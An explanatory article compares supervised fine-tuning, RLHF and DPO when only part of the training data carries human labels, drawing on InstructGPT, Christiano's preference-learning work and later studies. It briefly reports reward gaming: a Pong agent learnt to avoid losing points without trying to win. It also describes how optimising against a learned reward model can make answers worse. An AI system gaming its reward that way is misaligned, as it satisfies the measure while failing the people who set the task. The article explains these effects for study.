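# Does RLHF help or hurt when only part of the training data is labelled?

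## What partial labelling means and how the training steps work

Developers usually make a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of material that reflects human judgements about good and bad answers. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Both methods depend on people's time, so a project can easily end up with far more prompts than labels.

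Suppose a company has collected 10,000 questions from its customers, and its support staff have written good answers to 1,000 of them. The company can fine-tune a model on those 1,000 and set the other 9,000 aside. Or it can also ask the staff for some quicker judgements, train a scoring model on them, and use it to score the language model's answers to all 10,000 questions. Whether the second approach gives customers better or worse answers than the first depends a good deal on which labels are missing.

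### Which labels are missing

In the company's case, the missing labels are demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt (the input to the model, here a customer's question) paired with an answer for the model to imitate, written by a person or a stronger model. The other 9,000 questions are prompts without answers.

The company could instead have had its model draft two answers to every question and asked the staff to mark the better one. If the staff got through 1,000 pairs, the company would have 1,000 comparisons and 9,000 unjudged pairs. Those unjudged pairs would still contain answers, some of them perhaps very good.

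Some questions also have a single right answer, such as the refund due under the company's rules. If staff work out the correct amount for 1,000 of these questions, those amounts serve as correctness labels. A program can then check any number of the model's attempts at those 1,000 questions, but it cannot check attempts at the unlabelled ones.

These labels carry different amounts of information. A demonstration shows a whole answer. A comparison provides at most one bit, and both of the answers compared may be bad. A correctness label doesn't show how to reach the answer, but it can be reused to check new attempts. Real projects mix all of these, and an experiment where one kind of label is missing is weak evidence about what happens when another kind is missing.

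### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

SFT minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the demonstration (a word or a piece of one), and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns the probability $\pi_\theta$ to each token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of demonstrations $D_{\text{demo}}$. Training raises the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. A prompt without a demonstration has no $y$, so it contributes no term to the sum.

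The reward model learns from comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect numbers with verdicts, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big)$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for the prompt $x$, $r^*$ is the unobserved "true" reward behind people's preferences, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of the time.

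Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit an estimate $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{comp}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

in which $D_{\text{comp}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected. If the model scores the preferred answer one unit higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one unit higher, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way. Only differences matter. Adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing until someone fixes the zero point.

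Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this loss to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They shifted the reward scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They therefore kept each prompt's comparisons in one batch. This overlap matters when counting labels, because 36 comparisons from one prompt are much less informative than 36 comparisons from 36 prompts.

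### The reinforcement step

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximise

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{prompt}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\text{prompt}}$ is a set of prompts. The current model now writes the answer $y$ itself, which is what "on-policy" means. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the new model writes. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

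The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the new model is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer loses about 0.3 from its score, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the new model near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops the new model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because an answer is a string of discrete choices, gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm. The most common is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes small, bounded steps to raise the probability of answers that scored better than expected.

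The formula needs a prompt, a model that can answer it and a reward model that can score the answer. It does not use $y_w$, $y_l$ or a demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the comparison data and for the prompts in this step, but the formula does not require the prompts to come from that data, so a developer can use any prompts.

### DPO and the steps that can use a bare prompt

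Offline preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and the fresh answers, and trains the language model straight on a fixed set of comparisons. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the objective above. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises that objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

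The best model starts from the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to make the probabilities sum to 1, one divides the right-hand side by a constant for each prompt, $Z(x)$. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

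The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Only the first term is left. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, that term becomes a score which the language model itself supplies:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Putting $h_\theta$ into the reward-model loss where $r_\phi$ stood gives the DPO loss:

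$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{comp}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for every answer and the loss on each pair is 0.693. Once the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the update.

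According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often miss that DPO still learns a reward model, since $h_\theta$, a scaled log-ratio of two probabilities, serves as an implicit reward. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this holds only under certain conditions. Whether or not those conditions hold, the methods differ on partly labelled data because DPO averages over labelled pairs, while RLHF's reinforcement step averages over whatever prompts the developer supplies.

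| Training step | What one training example needs | What a prompt without a label adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | a prompt and a demonstration | nothing |
| Reward-model training | a prompt, two answers and a verdict | nothing |
| Reinforcement against a reward model | a prompt | an answer from the model, with a score |
| Reinforcement against known answers | a question and its correct answer | nothing |
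| DPO | a prompt, two answers and a verdict | nothing |

In the fourth row, the reward comes from checking an answer against a correctness label. A question without that label yields no reward, so plain reinforcement learning can't learn from it any more than SFT can. The advantage over SFT comes from using a learned reward model, which can score answers to prompts that no labeller saw because it may have picked up general features of good answers.

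The table needs two qualifications. First, a developer can have a model generate the missing labels and train on these pseudo-labels as if people had provided them. The training step in every row can then use unlabelled data, but it also trains on the model's mistakes. Second, SFT on 1,000 questions also changes how a model answers the other 9,000, because the same parameters produce all the answers. The reinforcement step therefore has to improve on a labelled-only model that already generalises to the unlabelled questions.

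### InstructGPT as a partly labelled project

Training is semi-supervised when it combines labelled and unlabelled examples. By that definition, ordinary RLHF has always been semi-supervised, as InstructGPT's prompt counts show. Ouyang and colleagues used separate sets of training prompts for the three steps, some with prompts written by their hired labellers and some with prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface.

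| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | none |

The reinforcement step therefore used about two and a half times as many prompts as the demonstration set, and none of them had a human label. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration set, whereas customers supplied every prompt in the reinforcement step. Most of the customer prompts in the labelled data were in the rankings.

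Still, InstructGPT is poor evidence that RLHF works well with few labels. The team collected rankings on 33,207 prompts, slightly more than the number of unlabelled prompts it then used. Each ranking gave at least six comparisons, so the team had at least 199,000 comparisons, far more labelled data than a company with 1,000 answered questions has.

The team also trained on ordinary pretraining text, which has no labels. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks, so in the version they named InstructGPT they added a term to the objective, weighted by $\gamma$, that keeps raising the probability of this text. The term repaired most of the damage without reducing labellers' preference for the model's outputs.

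### Where the idea came from

The researcher Paul Christiano described the general problem in an informal 2016 essay and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts and learns) receives a reward for every episode, such as one game. In Christiano's version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The rewards may be revealed at random, or the agent may request them for the episodes that would teach it most, aiming to limit both requests and training time. The baseline is an agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly from the others. The target is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if every episode had a label.

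A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games without access to the score. While an agent acted, the system picked pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a contractor marked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learnt from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, adjusted for a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the reward model's scores for everything it did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment; the abstract in the conference proceedings gives a figure of about 0.1%.

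On eight robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward at every step. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, it did slightly better than the full-reward agent, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that tends to lead to success. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the agent matched or nearly matched full-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, it could not get past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are confusing to judge. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small differences between the results from human and program labels deserve little weight.

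The experiments also compared Christiano's two kinds of labels, random and requested. To request labels, the system trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. The timing of the labels made a clearer difference. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent scored badly and drifted into behaviour that the reward model had never seen. In Pong it sometimes learnt to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

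A game has a score, so full annotation costs the experimenters nothing and they can measure exactly how close the agent came. Open-ended questions to a chat assistant have no such score, so full annotation means paying people to label everything, and a meaningful comparison is harder to set up.

### What a fair test needs

In InstructGPT, the SFT model learnt from demonstrations on 12,725 prompts. The RLHF model used the same demonstrations plus rankings on 33,207 more prompts. If people prefer the RLHF model's answers, it is again hard to tell whether the cause is the extra labels, the unlabelled prompts or training the model on its own answers.

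One remedy is to give both methods the same labels. SFT can learn from comparisons by imitating the preferred answers, and DPO can use the pairs directly. The other remedy is to spend the same amount on annotation for each method. If an annotator takes ten minutes to write a demonstration and two to make a comparison, then 1,000 comparisons cost as much as 200 demonstrations, so RLHF with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons should be compared with SFT on 1,200 demonstrations. To isolate the effect of the unlabelled prompts, an experimenter can run the reinforcement step twice with the same reward model, once on the labelled prompts alone and once on all the prompts.

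The labelled-only baseline also has to be a good one, as research on image classification showed in the 2010s. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt several semi-supervised methods on one network and gave the labelled-only baseline the same 1,000 rounds of tuning as each method. An earlier paper had reported that one of these methods cut the error rate on a standard image set from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of about 22 points. In the rebuilt version, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of about 4 points. The networks differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the original gain reflected a weak baseline. A model trained first on a different labelled image collection and then on only the 4,000 available labels reached 12.09%, better than every semi-supervised method in the study. By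 analogy, an experimenter who fine-tunes a raw language model when a capable fine-tuned one is freely available may be crediting the unlabelled prompts with gains that a better starting model would also have delivered.

Experimenters commonly create partial labelling by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. The survey *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) notes that they can then ignore any mismatch between labelled and unlabelled examples, because both come from the same source. Real projects can rarely ignore it. InstructGPT, for example, used a mixture of invented and customer prompts. Oliver and colleagues found that performance can fall sharply when the unlabelled images belong to different classes from the labelled ones. They also objected to tuning on large validation sets. In one standard benchmark, researchers trained on 1,000 labels and chose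 their settings with roughly 7,000 more, which a company would have used for training.

The last ingredient is a full-annotation baseline: the same model after SFT with every example labelled. It allows an experimenter to express the result as the share of the gap closed,

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{partial+RL}} - S_{\text{partial SFT}}}{S_{\text{full SFT}} - S_{\text{partial SFT}}}$$

where each $S$ is a score on the same test, with higher meaning better. Suppose the company's model gives an acceptable answer to 62% of test questions after SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, and to 74% after SFT on all 10,000. If SFT on the 1,000 followed by reinforcement reaches 71%, then $G = (71-62)/(74-62) = 0.75$, and the reinforcement step has closed three quarters of the gap. If the score drops to 59%, $G$ is −0.25 and the company should have stopped after SFT.

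$G$ follows the "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a related problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates it, that measure has the same form as $G$ but uses the weak model's own score as its floor. A strong model can score above that floor and still do worse than it would have done with simple SFT on a few good labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, which compares the result with SFT on the labelled samples alone. If this ratio is below 1, SFT is the better choice. $G$ already uses the labelled-only model as its floor, so its sign is enough to show whether the result beats that model.

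A method can score higher than the full-annotation baseline, even though that baseline is called a ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a mathematics experiment in which the floor was 11.4% accuracy and the ceiling 19.6%. A standard method reached 16.8%, or 66% of the gap, while a modified one reached 21.2%, or 120%. When the gap is this narrow, one point of accuracy changes the share by 12 percentage points. In the company's example, an error of two points in the reinforcement score would shift $G$ from 0.75 to 0.58 or 0.92. If the additional demonstrations are careless and full SFT does no better than partial SFT, $G$ has no useful meaning. The three raw scores should therefore accompany any reported share, along with the cost of any comparisons the reward model needed.

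## How a reward model carries a few labels to unlabelled prompts

Suppose one of the company's 9,000 unanswered questions is about getting a faulty kettle repaired. No member of staff has written an answer to it or compared two answers. In the reinforcement step, the language model drafts four answers, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. The average score is 0.2. Subtracting it leaves +1.0, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, and training moves the language model's parameters in the direction

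$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(r_i-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average score, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction that raises the probability of that answer fastest. The first two answers become more likely and the last two less likely, while the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the change. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected score instead of taking an average. If all four answers are terrible, training still makes the least terrible one more likely.

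Nobody has judged these drafts, so the update can draw only on the staff's comparisons on other questions and on pretraining. If the staff kept preferring answers that gave a date when the question was about late deliveries, the reward model may also give a high score to a repair answer with a date in it. Pretraining contributes because developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has already learnt a great deal about text. The reward model applies what it has learnt from both sources to answers sampled for the new question. If the staff's preference for dates was peculiar to a few questions, training spreads it to others as well.

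### A two-answer example

A small invented example shows when this can work. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the language model gives a good answer to a certain prompt with probability $p$. It writes two answers independently. If one is good and the other is bad, the reward model scores the good one higher with probability $a$. Training then favours the higher-scoring answer.

Both drafts are good with probability $p^2$, and then the choice doesn't matter. The pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$. The chosen answer is therefore good with probability

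$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,a$$

Subtracting $p$, the chance that a single draft is good, gives the gain:

$$2p(1-p)\big(a-\tfrac12\big)$$

| $p$ | $a$ | Chance that the chosen answer is good | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.450 | −0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.030 | +0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.974 | +0.024 |

The reward model has to do better than chance at comparing the language model's own answers. Developers usually test it on held-out comparisons, which may be easier. A reward model that can tell a helpful answer from a rude one may still fail to pick the better of two fluent answers that differ in one fact. The accuracy $a$ measured on labelled prompts can also be higher than the accuracy on unlabelled ones.

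At $p=0$ even an accurate reward model has no good answer to choose. When $p$ is small but not zero, more drafts help. At $p=0.02$, the chance of at least one good answer is about 4% with two drafts and 28% with sixteen, but the reward model must then find that answer among as many as fifteen bad ones. A model that hardly ever produces an acceptable answer therefore learns very little, a failure known as cold start. Near $p=1$ the gain shrinks again, because most pairs contain two good answers.

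If training reproduced the chosen answers exactly, a model that started at 0.5 would reach 0.625 after one round, 0.742 after two and 0.838 after three. This assumes $a$ stays at 0.75, which is optimistic. Training first removes the bad answers that the reward model scores low, so the remaining bad answers are increasingly ones it scores highly, and $a$ falls. If $a$ drops below 0.5, further training makes the answers worse, which is one way overoptimisation can happen.

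### When the detour through a reward model changes nothing

The example takes the reward model's accuracy as given. But the reward model learnt from the same comparisons that DPO could have used directly, so it is odd that going through it should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle. Processing data cannot add information about its source, a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Fitting a reward model to human comparisons can lose information about people's preferences, and sampling answers from the language model adds none.

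They then prove that, under idealised conditions, the two routes end in the same place. The simplest version of the proof sets $\beta=1$ and leaves out the reference model, replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. It also assumes that the possible reward models are exactly the log-probabilities $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ of the possible language models. Fitting the comparisons then selects some reward $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement step looks for the model whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, and

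$$e^{\hat r(x,y)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

so it returns $\hat\pi$. Direct training minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it also returns $\hat\pi$. A second theorem gives the same result for DPO with a reference model, provided the language model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution.

This argument holds for any number of comparisons, so a shortage of labels alone doesn't make RLHF better than direct training. Using unlabelled prompts doesn't make it better either, because $\hat\pi$ is already the best model for $\hat r$ on every prompt, including those without labels. RLHF can have an advantage only if one of the assumptions fails.

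*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses cases where one or both models are too limited, still assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the language model cannot represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF finds the best behaviour the language model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This second case is plausible, since InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model. When both models are limited in the same way, the two methods again perform equally well.

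### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the tie holds in practice by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on about 117,000 demonstrations. From that starting point, they ran ordinary DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons and separately trained a reward model on the same comparisons.

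The on-policy method was online DPO rather than PPO. The language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. Sampling took place in one batch rather than continuously. Both methods therefore used the same loss, settings and number of updates, and only the pairs differed. Online DPO did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge on 600 test posts. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

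Swamy and colleagues attribute the result to judging being easier than writing, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. A simple rule might recognise a good summary even though writing one takes a complicated procedure. If neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples, they will need fewer comparisons to learn the reward model than to learn the policy. On this account, the reinforcement step adds no information, but it needs to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches among all possible policies.

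Reward models that scored a whole answer at once predicted held-out human choices better than models that added up token probabilities, as DPO does. They were also better at picking the best of many samples. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

The team also ran two tests designed to remove online DPO's advantage. In the first, the task was to write two-word summaries, which is hardly more difficult than judging them. Online DPO improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the team replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A perfect judge would then need every reference summary, and could write perfect summaries by copying them. Online DPO brought no improvement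 in this test.

These two tests are weaker than they look, because the two-answer example predicts the same results without any theory of judging and writing. Many two-word drafts will be identical or equally good, which leaves little to choose between. A reward model also has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so its accuracy on ROUGE-L may be barely above one half. Swamy and colleagues also cut the number of comparisons and found that online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead in win rate. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but the hypothesis only requires the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, so a constant lead is weak evidence for it. All these models had also been through SFT on the full set of demonstrations, so the result is a poor guide to projects where demonstrations are scarce.

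Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-style model need not learn to write good answers in order to judge them. This counts against a stronger form of the idea, that such a model judges badly because it must learn both. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would still have less than one chance in 100 million.

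An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle whose answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. A DPO-style model built on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learnt to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, against 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the DPO-style model produced no correct routes itself. The experiment doesn't contradict the weaker claim that simple judges need fewer examples.

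Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual weakness of DPO-style judges to relying too much on exact wording. Suppose the staff prefer "We will refund you within five days". Training a DPO-style judge on that preference makes those words more probable, but may not make "Your money will be back by Friday" more probable. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, in which the two sentences may lie close together. The team trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between chat answers, starting from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models did better when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated, while DPO-style judges did as well or better on mathematics and code.

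In a partly labelled project, a separate reward model should help when the unlabelled questions call for familiar kinds of answers in new words. These results give no reason to expect an advantage if the unlabelled questions come from a new subject.

The best formal support for training a reward model first comes from Shi and colleagues. In their task, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features of an answer. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, these are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. But reaching 0.007 requires a method that limits the number of features directly, which quickly becomes impractical to compute. The usual practical substitute has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.083, which is hardly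 better than DPO's 0.1 with these values. Nobody builds a chat reward model this way, so the result shows that a statistical advantage is possible but doesn't measure its size in practice.

### What the unlabelled prompts themselves contribute

Everything so far concerns the reward model, which could be just as useful if the reinforcement step ran only on labelled prompts. One of Swamy and colleagues' experiments comes close to isolating the effect of adding unlabelled prompts. They added the posts from the SFT data to the online DPO step, had the language model summarise them and used the reward model to rank the summaries. By their account this nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate hardly changed.

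The experiment shows that more unlabelled prompts of the same kind may add next to nothing once a project has tens of thousands of comparisons. It doesn't show that unlabelled prompts are useless. The added posts had no comparisons, but the model had already learnt from their demonstrations, and they were the same kind of Reddit post as the rest. A company with 1,000 labelled questions about deliveries and 9,000 unlabelled ones about everything else is in a different position.

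The theory of semi-supervised learning gives a reason to expect this. Unlabelled inputs can improve a prediction only if their distribution is related to the labels. For example, if photographs of cats and dogs fall into two clumps, one for each animal, a single label in each clump can be enough to classify most of the other photographs. If the clumps are unrelated to the labels, adding more unlabelled photographs won't help.

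In preference learning, the input is a prompt with its answers, and the label is a human judgment of those answers. A collection of customer questions can show that many people ask about refunds, but not whether the staff prefer short or long answers. Sampled answers can reveal more, for example if correct answers to a calculation tend to agree while wrong ones vary. But ordinary RLHF doesn't use such patterns to improve the reward model, which stays frozen throughout the reinforcement step. Unlabelled prompts can then help only by giving the language model more practice at scoring well under the existing reward model. If the language model can't be good at everything, these prompts also affect what it does well, because it will tend to become better at the kinds of questions that appear most often in training.

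### Using sampled answers to steady the estimate

Unlabelled data can also improve the preference estimate itself. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the fact that developers often know exactly which model wrote the answers that people compared. That model can easily write any number of further answers to the same prompts. These extra answers are the unlabelled data, so the method needs no unlabelled prompts.

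With one labelled pair per prompt, the estimate depends partly on which two answers happened to come up. To reduce this element of luck, Ye and colleagues first train an auxiliary model on the comparisons. It predicts which answer a person would prefer and can take a more flexible form than Bradley-Terry. They then train the main model on the loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_\theta(c_i,z_i)\;-\;\bar\ell_\theta(c_i)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{c^*\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\bar\ell_\theta(c^*)\Big]$$

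where $c_i$ is a labelled pair of answers with its prompt, $z_i$ is the human verdict and $\ell_\theta$ is the usual comparison loss. The term $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the loss one would expect if the verdict came from the auxiliary model, and $c^*$ is a fresh pair of answers to the same prompt from the reference model.

The first term is ordinary training. The second subtracts the auxiliary model's prediction for the labelled pair, and the third adds back its prediction for a typical pair. If the labelled pair is unusual, these two terms remove much of the distortion it would cause. Provided the reference model wrote the labelled answers, they cancel on average even if the auxiliary model is wrong, so its mistakes do not bias the result.

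The main theorem shows that, to leading order, the variance of this estimate (how much it would change with a different sample of comparisons) is no larger than under ordinary training, so with enough data the new method is at least as precise. A further theorem extends the improvement to the quality of the language model's answers. There is no gain if the reference model always writes the same answer, since every fresh pair then matches the labelled one. There is also no gain if the main model has exactly the right form, which is the classical condition again. The same parameters then fit best whichever answers come up, so knowing how the answers are distributed doesn't help.

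The theorem is harder to rely on when there are few labels. It requires the auxiliary model's largest error to shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate, and the auxiliary model learns from the same comparisons as the main one. With 1,000 comparisons, the auxiliary model may be too inaccurate for the guarantee to be very useful.

The method did well in experiments with ample labels. Ye and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. A GPT model preferred the method's answers to DPO's in 78% to 81% of cases, depending on how randomly the models sampled. The strongest of the nine baselines was a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels. The GPT model preferred the method's answers to that baseline's in 64% of cases with the least random sampling and 53% with the most. The gains were smaller on Reddit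 summaries, where the team used a public reference model that had not written the labelled summaries. None of these tests measured how the benefit changes as labels become scarce.

### Does the gain need reinforcement learning?

A developer with a good reward model could skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune on the highest-scoring draft instead. In the kettle example, the four weights would change from +1.0, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.8 to 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the update formula would otherwise be the same. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model is rewarded only for reproducing the demonstration.

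Fine-tuning on the best draft doesn't push the model away from bad answers, and that may be a real loss. Jiang and colleagues describe 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues that penalised wrong answers and gave no reward for right ones. On reasoning tasks, this often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. But those tasks had known answers, and a reward model trained on a few comparisons will sometimes penalise a good answer, so the result may not carry over.

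Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues tested the simpler method directly in an earlier paper, *SuperHF* (2023). They suspected that the reward model was the important part of RLHF and that PPO mainly added instability. Their method samples several answers to a prompt (16, for example), fine-tunes on the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, then repeats this with the updated model. They compared it with PPO on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using the same reward model for both.

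When the model had already been fine-tuned on 12,379 demonstrations, SuperHF and PPO both raised its score on new prompts. SuperHF raised it more and was much easier to tune. Across 100 runs with different settings, 85% of the SuperHF runs improved the reward, compared with 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs broke down completely. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random starts, but SuperHF took about six times as long to train. The PPO code needed months of adjustment to work at all, so some of PPO's poor results may be due to that implementation.

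A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, scored the answers to new prompts, but the two reward models tended to agree, so this wasn't much of an independent check. Drawing 16 answers and returning the best one, with no further training, was already competitive with several of the trained models, which supports the view that much of the benefit comes from the reward model. Swamy and colleagues got their gains from fresh answers and a reward model without PPO, which also supports this view. But they did not run PPO for comparison, so their results don't show whether it would have added anything.

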